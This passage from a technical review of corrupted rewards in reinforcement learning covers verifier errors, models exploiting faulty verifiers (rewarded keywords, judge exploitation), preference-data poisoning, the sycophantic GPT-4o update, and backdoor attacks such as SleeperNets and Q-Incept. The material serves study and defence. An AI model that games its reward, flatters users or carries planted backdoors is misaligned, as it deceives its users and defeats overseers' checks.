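where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reported rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether p falls towards 0 or rises towards 1. For a positive J, the formula predicts that random errors slow training but do not change where it ends. With J = 0.5, the researchers estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps. A model that never answers correctly has p = 1 and stays there, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

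They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipping the test results at random. The table shows how often the model solved a new problem at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it did so about 12.8 per cent of the time.

| J | Wrong answers accepted (ρ⁺) | Correct answers rejected (ρ⁻) | Problems solved |
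|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The effect of training depended on the sign of J, as the formula predicts. At a false positive rate of 50 per cent the model learned almost nothing, while at 60 per cent training left it unable to solve more than a few problems. The two rows with J = 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

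The experiment ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. More steps would not always close the gap. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiment, but they show that with the penalty, training settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. A smaller J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model ends up permanently worse.

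### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Verifier errors often affect every answer to a question, for example when the answer key is wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated such errors by choosing questions at random and reversing the rewards for all their answers, using PPO rather than GRPO. When they reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent without reversals. At 50 per cent, where J is 0, training failed.

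With GRPO, the effect of such flips is easy to calculate. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A − p · A = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 0.4 a fifth of the signal remains, and it still points the right way.

When Lv and colleagues applied the same noise to another model, Llama-3.1-8B, flipping the rewards for 30 per cent of questions, its score on MATH-500 fell to 0. J was then 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. They attribute the failure to the model's weaker reasoning, which also limited its performance with correct rewards.

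Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen without checking its answers, rewarding it only for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Its score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its answer until it ran out of space. Much of the improvement with 40 per cent of rewards flipped may therefore have come from Qwen adopting a style of reasoning it had already learned, which even a weak reward signal can encourage.

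Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar experiments with GRPO on short Python exercises, where the reward was the share of each exercise's three tests passed. After training without errors, Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 on new exercises. Flipping up to 20 per cent of the groups lowered the average score by less than 1 percentage point, and flipping 30 per cent lowered it by about 2. At 40 per cent it dropped substantially. These averages are uncertain because the evaluation had only 90 exercises and each setting had three to six runs. At 20 per cent, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

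Plesner and colleagues also compared flipping the rewards of single answers with flipping those of whole groups of answers to the same question. Lv and colleagues had flipped whole groups because they expected errors in single answers to do little more than slow training, but Plesner and colleagues found that single-answer errors did more harm. With 10 per cent of rewards flipped, the best score was 0.891 for whole groups and 0.864 (from only two runs) for single answers, compared with 0.900 without errors. Flipping by group either keeps the order of a group's answers or reverses it completely, whereas flipping single answers scrambles it.

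### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random errors in the reward occur regardless of what the model writes, so the model cannot learn to cause them. Many real errors depend on features of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. The error rate then changes during training as the model writes such answers more or less often.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one faulty rule at a time to this perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers per question. The table gives the share of correct answers on new sums. The untrained models have two figures because their accuracy depends on how randomly they choose words.

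| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% or 53.3% | 16.2% or 28.3% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
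| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A rule that rewards answers containing the word "python" takes Qwen from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. At the start of training, about a fifth of its answers are correct, so working out the sum earns about 0.2 on average, while writing "python" always earns 1. The group comparison therefore reinforces the keyword. Once nearly every answer contains it, all the rewards in a group are 1, so the advantages are all 0 and training does not favour correct answers over wrong ones.

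The same happens with "Certainly", but the consequences are milder because the model still works through the sum step by step. After "python", it writes a short program that it cannot run and then makes up the output.

J does not predict this collapse. The faulty verifier never rejects a correct answer, so ρ⁻ is 0 and J = 1 − ρ⁺, which cannot be negative. According to the formula for random errors, the model could therefore stop improving but never get worse. J also starts high, because few of the untrained model's answers contain the keyword and ρ⁺ is low.

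Egashira and colleagues propose a better predictor, the conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the untrained model's answers that contain a pattern. A negative value means that answers with the pattern are worse than the others. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Training collapsed when the rewarded phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of the untrained model's answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions without answering, and final accuracy was 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of answers. The model stopped using this phrase before it did harm, and reached an accuracy of 89 per cent.

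A verifier that makes fewer errors can even produce worse models. Models trained with a verifier that also accepted answers slightly above or below the true sum stayed at a mediocre level. When Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors, but the models did worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

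False negatives did less damage, even when they were extreme. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers.

The results held over three runs and for a model with 32 billion parameters. But a model can only exploit an error it has found. Another Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned normally. The models also stopped exploiting the keyword when the verifier accepted it only half the time.

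Occasionally using a perfect verifier helps, although one may not exist, and if it does, it takes substantial resources to run. Using it at every tenth step was enough to rescue most of the models that had merely stopped improving. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

Models also find accidental errors, unlike the ones Egashira and colleagues planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted empty phrases typical of the start of an argument. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the answers from the model trained against it consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Other errors remain harmless for long periods. When a set of programming tests accepted some wrong programs, the training reward rose, but accuracy on new problems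 did not fall and the errors did not spread over 800 steps.

### Why "good enough" and "destructive" can both be right

According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues study a different kind of error from Zhu and Kang (2026), whose title, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seems to contradict theirs. Plesner and colleagues draw new random flips every time a question comes up, so a question with reversed rewards in one round usually has correct ones in the next. Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers the model had given. The key then marks the model's mistake as correct, and the correct answer as wrong, every time the question appears. On such a question ρ⁻ is 1, so J = −ρ⁺, which is negative whenever the model repeats the mistake.

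Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answer key was replaced with wrong answers, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. These drops are much smaller than the "python" collapse, probably because the wrong answers differ from question to question, so no single trick works on all of them. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers they had collected were correct. If such answers aren't removed, an experiment contains less noise than reported, and training looks more robust than it is.

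The "good enough" claim also has limits, because the result depended on the judge when Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a judge of 30 billion parameters reached 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That looks like a model exploiting its judge, although a single run with each judge can't prove it. Plesner and colleagues state that they did not establish robustness to persistent biases.

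Random errors can also lower accuracy substantially. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, which had a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

The choice of model may skew the evidence on faulty rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Rewarding answers at random raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to details of the training algorithm or to the model's general strength.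 Whichever explanation is right, good results on this benchmark are weak evidence that a model can learn from faulty rewards. Gupta and Joshi therefore propose a reporting protocol for verifier errors that includes tests on more than one model family.

### Poisoned preference data

Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, cannot be checked against an answer key. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model on these comparisons. An attacker who can edit the records can reverse some of the preferences.

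Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculated how many reversals such an attack needs. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, let m measure how strongly the model favours the first answer over the second, relative to a reference model. The label o is +1 if the person preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The loss is

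log(1 + e^(−o·m))

Its slope with respect to m is −o / (1 + e^(o·m)). Reversing the label makes it o / (1 + e^(−o·m)). Since 1 / (1 + e^(o·m)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−o·m)) add up to 1 for any m, the reversal changes the slope by exactly o throughout training.

Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In that case, each reversal shifts the gradient of the total loss by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero. If the gradient at the attacker's target weights is g, the attacker needs a set of reversals whose shifts add up to −g, so

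number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

For example, if β is 0.1 and g has length 20, the attacker must reverse at least 100 labels. The actual number may be higher, since the shifts must point in the right directions, and some targets cannot be reached. Finding the smallest set of labels to reverse is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives two algorithms that succeed under certain conditions and tests them on a public dataset of human preferences.

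The bound does not apply directly to modern language models. In a neural network, the shift caused by reversing a label depends on the current weights, so an attacker can't add up the effects in advance.

### Two faults at OpenAI

Preference training has also gone wrong without an attacker. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published accounts of two cases.

The first occurred during the work described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings of its text. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. For a verifier with two reward levels, this would mean J = −1. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. A reversed reward would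 usually lead to gibberish, but OpenAI explains that the text remained fluent because the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

The same project had a less dramatic fault that came from the ratings. OpenAI had asked raters to make sure that summaries were accurate, and the raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. Copying reliably produces accurate summaries, so it worked much like a keyword that the verifier always accepts.

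The second case reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it explained that its training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and that this update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, adds that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

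Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the hands-on tests did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The company later concluded that its evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to detect the behaviour and that the A/B tests had lacked the right signals. An A/B test that measures whether users like the answers is a poor check on a model that has learned to please them, because the test has the same error as the training reward.

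## Perturbing several stages at once

Suppose the cart's sensor and motor are each wrong on one trip in ten, independently. Either fault alone lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.25. Together they lower it to 0.05, rather than the 0 that adding the two losses would give, because on one trip in a hundred both errors occur and cancel out. An adversary limited to the same error rates would lower the average to −0.3 by causing sensor and motor errors on different trips, so that they never cancel, and only at blocked junctions.

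A policy protected against perturbations at one stage may still be vulnerable at another. For example, a cart that always waits is safe from a bad sensor but not from a bad motor.

### An attack that needs two stages

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an attacker with access to two stages can sometimes do what neither stage allows alone. Their learner trains for T episodes of H steps each, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The attacker wants it to adopt a target policy. It may replace actions, falsify rewards or do both, but only at steps where the learner departs from the target policy. The attack succeeds if, judged by the reported rewards, every departure from the target policy lowers the learner's total. The paper has two main theorems for this setting:

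- *One stage can fail.* In some environments, and for some target policies, no attack on the rewards alone succeeds, and no attack on the actions alone succeeds.
- *Two stages always work.* An attack on both succeeds for any target policy, without knowledge of the environment, against any learner whose regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of changed actions and the total change in reward then grow no faster than √T either.

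The proof of the first theorem uses two states, which we can picture as rooms. In room 1, staying earns 0.25, and in room 2 it earns 0.6. Switching rooms earns 1 from either. An episode lasts two steps, and the attacker wants the agent to stay every time. The table compares two ways to spend an episode that starts in room 1, by the reward the learner would see:

| Attack | Stay, then stay | Switch, then stay |
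|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Rewards only | 0.5 | 0.6 or more |
| Actions only | 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An attacker who perturbs rewards can report a reward no lower than 0 for switching. Switching puts the agent in room 2, where staying is the target action, so the attacker cannot change its reward of 0.6. An attacker who perturbs actions can turn "switch" into "stay". The agent then remains in room 1 and earns 0.25 twice, the same as under the target policy, so the learner has no reason to prefer the target. This failure is only a tie, and it arises because the target policy requires the worst available action, a case that Liu and Lai had already excluded from their attack on actions.

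The joint attack makes the agent stay and reports a reward of 0 for it. In general, whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports 0. This always works because the learner can't gain by departing. At the last step, the target action earns its true reward, which the theorem assumes is positive on average, and any other choice earns 0. At earlier steps, the environment executes the target action whatever the learner chooses, so every choice leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. A learner that departs therefore loses the current reward without improving its later ones.

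The regret argument for Liu and Lai's attack also applies here, limiting the number of departures to regret / μ, where μ is the smallest average reward for any target action. If μ is 0.25 and the learner's regret over T episodes is 10√T, the regret over a million two-step episodes is 10,000, so the learner departs at most 40,000 times, or on 2 per cent of steps. Over a hundred million episodes, the limit falls to 0.2 per cent. Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every such learner if its total corruption grows more slowly than √T, because one existing algorithm, BARBAR-RL, still learns well under that much corruption.

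The environment carries out the target policy from the first episode. Training then leads the learner to choose the same actions itself, so the behaviour remains after the attack stops.

The first theorem depends heavily on the rule that the attacker intervenes only at departures. Without it, an attacker could report a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. Each departure would then lose the learner a full point, so false rewards alone would always be enough. However, the attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards throughout training, and the total falsification would grow in proportion to T. This is a burden for an attacker but not for a bug in a scoring program. The theorem therefore limits low-effort, deliberate attacks and has little bearing on faults.

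The bounds on the reward matter just as much. If the attacker could report −0.2 for switching, then switching and staying would total 0.4, less than the target's 0.5. Rangi and colleagues prove that with unbounded rewards, an attack on the rewards alone always succeeds, again with total manipulation of order √T. Experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this result. Their attacker ruined agents on Hopper through the rewards alone, using penalties several times larger than any reward the agent could earn. Rejecting rewards outside the possible range is a useful precaution because, in some environments, an attacker limited to a small amount of manipulation must then control the actions as well.

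All these results are for problems small enough to store in a table and for learners with a proven limit on their regret. Neural networks usually have no such limit.

### The best attack and the best defence

An attacker on a frozen policy faces a planning problem. McMahan and colleagues cover every combination of stages by building an MDP for the attacker in which each ordinary time step becomes four moves, one at each of their attack surfaces. The attacker's state records the step so far, so it grows from s at the first move to (s, o), (s, o, a) and (s, o, a, r), where o is the observation. At each move the attacker chooses from the permitted substitutes for the latest signal. If it has no access to a stage, the only permitted choice there is the true signal. The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), so that four moves discount the future as much as one ordinary step.

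This MDP is larger than the original but still manageable. The junction has two states, two observations, two actions and three possible rewards, which gives the attacker at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 24 = 38 states. Standard planning methods find the best attack in polynomial time, which means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker that knows neither the environment nor the policy can learn the attack by trial and error. Attacking several stages is therefore not a fundamentally harder problem than attacking one. The best joint attack does at least as much harm as the best attack on any single stage, because the attacker can leave the other stages alone.

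Defence is harder because the agent has to commit to a policy knowing that the attacker will respond with the best attack on it. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is hard because the agent is uncertain about the true state, and it remains hard when the agent may use only memoryless policies.

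When the agent sees the true state and the attacker can change only states, actions and rewards, both sides know the situation and take turns. An optimal defence is then computable in polynomial time in many cases. Against an attacker that replaces actions to minimise the agent's reward, for example, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

V_h(s) = max over a of min over ã in B(s, a) of [ r(s, ã) + average of V_{h+1}(s′) ]

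For each command a, the agent works out the most harmful action ã that the attacker could substitute, and it picks the command whose worst case is best. Choosing at random would not help, because this attacker sees the command before acting. The swerving car in the NR-MDP benefited from randomness because its adversary had to act without knowing which way the car would steer.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the theory on a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. The agent has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and −20 for entering lava, and the best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left. False observations there led the agent into lava and lowered its total to −100. Replacing its actions lowered the total to −160, and moving the agent to other squares lowered it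 to 0. The optimal defence takes a path between the two regions and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. It loses no reward because the safe path in this grid is as short as the dangerous one. Each attack perturbed only one stage, so the results don't show how much a joint attack would add.

### Training against observation and action attacks together

These exact methods need a list of all states, which a robot with continuous joint angles does not have. Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks as joint adversaries instead. Their model, the action and state-adversarial MDP (ASA-MDP), combines the state-adversarial MDP with a version of the NR-MDP. At each step the adversary sees the true state s and outputs two perturbations, ā_s and ā_a, whose components lie between −1 and 1. The agent observes

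s̃ = s · (1 + κ · ā_s)

and draws its action a from π(a | s̃). The environment then executes

ã = a + η · ā_a

The reward and the next state follow from s and ã. The numbers κ and η set the strength of the observation and action perturbations, respectively. If one is 0, only the other perturbation remains, and if both are 0, the result is an ordinary MDP.

With κ = 0.1, the adversary can turn a velocity reading of 2 into anything from 1.8 to 2.2, but it cannot change a reading of 0. The action perturbation, by contrast, can change an action of any value. Equal values of κ and η therefore don't mean equally severe attacks, and Erdem and Üre leave developing a common measure to future work.

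They trained agents with PPO on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum and balancing it (PendulumSwingup), spinning a hinge with a robot finger (FingerSpin), and running with a cheetah-like robot (CheetahRun). Scores on these tasks run up to about 1,000. They used perturbation strengths from 0.05 to 0.25, repeated each training run with five random seeds, and reported the median agent's score over 20 episodes.

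To find out whether robustness carries over from one stage to another, they trained some agents against action attacks and others against observation attacks, then swapped the adversaries. They conclude that neither kind of robustness implies the other. Erdem (2025), in *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, gives the detailed results. The table shows how the swapped agents scored relative to agents trained for the attack in question, across 25 combinations of training and test strength:

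| Task | Action-trained agents under observation attacks | Observation-trained agents under action attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PendulumSwingup | −83% to +220% | −16% to +72% |
| FingerSpin | −99% to +422% | −51% to +28% |
| CheetahRun | mostly −30% to −94% | −14% to 0% |

The evidence is much stronger for action-trained agents under observation attacks than for the reverse. On FingerSpin, these agents did worse in 23 of the 25 combinations, often by more than 80 per cent. The gain of 422 per cent is possible only because the agent trained for that attack scored below 200. Under action attacks, observation-trained agents lost little on CheetahRun, and on PendulumSwingup they beat the action-trained agents in more than half of the combinations. This may be partly because the action attacks were weak. On CheetahRun they did little damage even to agents with no robust training, so there was little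 robustness to transfer.

### The naive adversary and the balanced one

Erdem and Üre found that a simple joint adversary, a single network that outputs both perturbations as one vector, concentrates on the observations. Their alternative, ASA-PPO, uses a network with shared layers followed by separate outputs for the observation and action perturbations. The action output also takes the observation perturbation as input, because a false observation changes the action the agent chooses, which the adversary then perturbs. The training objective averages the two outputs' log-probabilities, so both count equally in each update. The agent and the adversary train in turns, as in ATLA.

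The next table shows scores under joint attack. Both attack strengths were 0.05 for the pendulum and finger tasks and 0.10 for the cheetah task. Without an attack, every agent except the one trained on random noise scored above 880 on all three tasks.

| Trained against | Pendulum, naive | Pendulum, balanced | Finger, naive | Finger, balanced | Cheetah, naive | Cheetah, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
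| Random noise at both stages | 734 | 193 | 249 | 15 | 731 | 518 |
| Action attacks | 197 | 793 | 31 | 17 | 593 | 880 |
| Observation attacks | 913 | 441 | 486 | 12 | 787 | 720 |
| Naive joint attacks | 920 | – | 877 | – | 906 | – |
| Balanced joint attacks | – | 922 | – | 798 | – | 915 |

The FingerSpin results show most clearly that training against attacks at one stage does not protect an agent when several stages are attacked together. The balanced adversary, using perturbations of 0.05 at each stage, reduced the scores of both an agent trained against observation attacks and one trained against action attacks to almost zero. An agent trained against both kinds of attack at once still scored 798.

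Some of the averages include episodes in which the agent failed completely. On the pendulum, the action-trained agent averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 394, which is what it would get by scoring about 984 in four of twenty episodes and 0 in the other sixteen.

The evidence that the naive adversary favours observations is indirect. Under its attack, action-trained agents did worse than observation-trained ones on every task. But under the "balanced" adversary's attack, action-trained agents did better on every task, by 352 points on the pendulum, which by the same reasoning would suggest that this adversary favours actions. A safer conclusion is that the two adversaries divide their attacks differently between observations and actions.

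The dashes in the table mean that neither jointly trained agent was tested against the other's adversary. Erdem and Üre compared the two only under attacks on a single stage. Under an observation attack on the pendulum, the ASA-PPO agent scored 932 and the agent trained against the naive adversary scored 679. The lower score is odd because the naive adversary had concentrated on observations, and Erdem and Üre attribute it to the strength of those perturbations during training. The ASA-PPO agent led by between 3 and 7 per cent on the finger and the cheetah, and the two were level under action attacks on the pendulum.

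They also report that agents without robust training suffered most under joint attacks. But Erdem points out that a joint adversary has a larger budget, because it may use the full permitted perturbation at both stages. This comparison can't separate the effect of combining stages from the effect of attacking harder. A fairer test would divide one budget between the stages, which again requires a common measure.

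### Joint training and changed dynamics

Joint training made the agents less robust to large changes in dynamics. Erdem and Üre varied the mass of the pendulum and the cheetah, and the damping of the finger's hinge, from a quarter of the normal value to twice the normal value. The jointly trained agents coped moderately well with small changes, but under large ones their scores fell more sharply than those of agents trained against a single kind of attack. Erdem calls their robustness to changed dynamics unsatisfactory.

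Tessler and colleagues had found that training against action perturbations alone usually helped when a robot's mass changed, so perturbing a second stage as well may have reduced this benefit. Erdem and Üre suggest that the stronger adversary led the agents to specialise in resisting attacks, and they propose combining joint training with randomly varying the physics.

### Perturbations that persist over time

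An earlier method for joint attacks starts from the observation that real disturbances seldom change direction at every step. A wind from the south-east will probably still blow from there a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore limit both the size of each perturbation p and its change from one step to the next:

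‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

ε̄ is usually set to ε/5, so an adversary needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

The limited adversaries sometimes did more damage to existing robust agents than the unlimited ones, even though an extra limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger. This is probably because the limit leaves fewer attacks to search through, so training finds a good one more easily, an explanation Liang and colleagues also give. The unlimited adversaries had therefore missed the worst case, and robustness scores based on them were too high.

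Their defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries where ATLA trains only against the latest adversary. It repeats four steps:

1. It tests every agent in the collection against every adversary.
2. From the results it calculates an equilibrium, a mix of agents and a mix of adversaries such that neither side would gain by changing its own mix.
3. It trains a new agent against the mix of adversaries and adds it to the collection.
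4. It trains a new adversary against the mix of agents and adds that too.

Liang and colleagues prove that this process reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length and the agent has finitely many actions. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and each round adds a new policy until the process reaches an equilibrium. The number of policies can be enormous, and the proof does not cover the paper's experiments, which use robots with continuous actions.

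For joint attacks, GRAD's adversary chooses a single direction to push the agent's behaviour. Separate procedures translate this direction into a change to the observation and a change to the action. The search is no larger than for one stage, but unlike ASA-PPO's adversary, GRAD's cannot push the two stages in unrelated directions.

On five MuJoCo tasks, GRAD outperformed every other method tested under joint attack, including alternating training against the same kind of joint adversary. Its lead on Humanoid, a simulated human body, was more than 20 per cent under ordinary joint attacks. Under attacks that persist over time, the lead was at least 10 per cent on every task and 30 per cent on several. Longer training may explain some of the lead, because GRAD agents trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the alternating baselines for 2 or 10 million.

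Liang and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against each finished agent. This is a stricter test than the one by Erdem and Üre, who appear to have reused adversaries from training. Erdem and Üre did not compare their method with GRAD, so it is unclear which gives better protection. In both studies, the agents learned from unperturbed rewards.

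## Backdoors planted in training and triggered after deployment

Some attackers perturb one signal while a policy is learning and a different one after deployment. Suppose an attacker tampers with the cart's training so that it goes whenever a yellow sticker is in view. Without the sticker, the cart goes at clear junctions, waits at blocked ones and earns its usual 0.5, so it passes every ordinary test. When the attacker puts a sticker at each junction, the cart always goes and its average falls to −1.5. Such planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger.

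The sticker is a tiny perturbation that should not affect a cart trained without tampering. It causes harm because the backdoored cart learned during training to react to it.

### Success and stealth

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) gives the attacker two aims. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and let a⁺ be the target action, the one the attacker wants. Let π⁺ be the policy learned in the tampered training, and π a policy trained the same way without tampering.

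- *Success.* The policy takes the target action when it sees the trigger. The average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over all states should be as close to 1 as possible.
- *Stealth.* The policy performs normally when there is no trigger. The average of |V^π⁺(s) − V^π(s)| over all states, measured in the original environment, should be as close to 0 as possible.

The cart with the sticker achieves both aims exactly. For continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, researchers count an attack as successful if the action is close enough to the target.

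Stealth in this sense concerns only the reward the finished policy earns, so an attack can meet this definition and still be obvious to anyone who inspects the training data.

### Attacks through the reward

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training observations, often 1 per cent or less, and makes the target action look best whenever the trigger is present. The attacker can do this by changing the reward, the action that leads to the outcome, or the environment's response.

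TrojDRL, which Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the reward. In triggered states, the learner receives +c for the target action and −c for any other. Its estimates are then

target action: c + γ · V(state after the target action)

other action: −c + γ · V(state after the other action)

The target action looks better only if 2c is larger than γ times the difference between the two future values, so c has to be large if the target action does lasting harm.

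SleeperNets, a 2024 attack by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, changes the reward based on the value of the next state. The learner receives 1 − γ · V(next state) for the target action and −γ · V(next state) for any other. When it adds the discounted value of the next state, the value terms cancel, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for the rest. The learner therefore favors the target action by the same margin however harmful that action is. The attacker needs to know the next state to calculate this reward, so it edits completed episodes before the learner uses them.

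### Rewards within their normal range

Both attacks can require rewards that the environment would never produce. In an example from Rathbun and colleagues, the agent starts with a choice of two actions. The good action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the good action has a value of 99 and the target action a value of 0. TrojDRL would need a c above 49.5, and SleeperNets would set the reward for the good action to −99, although the true rewards are all between 0 and 1. In the Atari game Q*bert, where true rewards are also between 0 and 1, the two attacks produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6.

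Clipping rewards to the normal range, or rejecting those outside it, removes most of this influence. The attacker can then raise the reported reward for the target action no higher than 1 and lower the reward for the good action no further than 0. TrojDRL can also force the agent to take the target action in some triggered states, but Rathbun and colleagues prove that this does not help in their example, because forcing an action changes how often the learner tries it without changing the action's value.

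In the joint attack that Rangi and colleagues studied, forcing the target action does help, because the learner records a reward of 0 for the other action it had chosen. Under TrojDRL, the learner records the forced action as the one it took, so it gets no false information about the alternatives.

"Inception", the method Rathbun and colleagues propose, credits the target action with the results of a better one. The attacker finds steps where the agent did well, then edits the stored record so that the agent appears to have seen the trigger and taken the target action. These are the learner's estimates in the example when all rewards stay between 0 and 1:

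| Attack | Target action | Good action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 1 | 99 |
| Rewards and forced actions | 1 | 99 |
| Rewards and inception | 100 | 99 |

In an idealised version of the attack, the target action is the best one in every triggered state, and a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the tampered environment if and only if it is optimal in the original environment. This version assumes that the attacker knows the best action in every state. The practical version, Q-Incept, trains its own DQN to estimate the best action.

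The next table shows how often PPO agents took the target action when they saw the trigger. All three attacks were limited to the normal range of rewards. CAGE-2 is a simulation of defending a computer network.

| Task and target action | Steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, do nothing | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert, move right | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
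| Frogger, move down | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| CAGE-2, do nothing | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway, merge right | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

Success depends heavily on how much the target action reduces the agent's reward. In Breakout, the player can often stand still without losing anything, and every attack works. Merging at the wrong moment causes a crash that ends the episode, and Q-Incept succeeds less than two thirds of the time even with a tenth of the steps poisoned. The attack depends on the edited actions, and without them its success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5 per cent.

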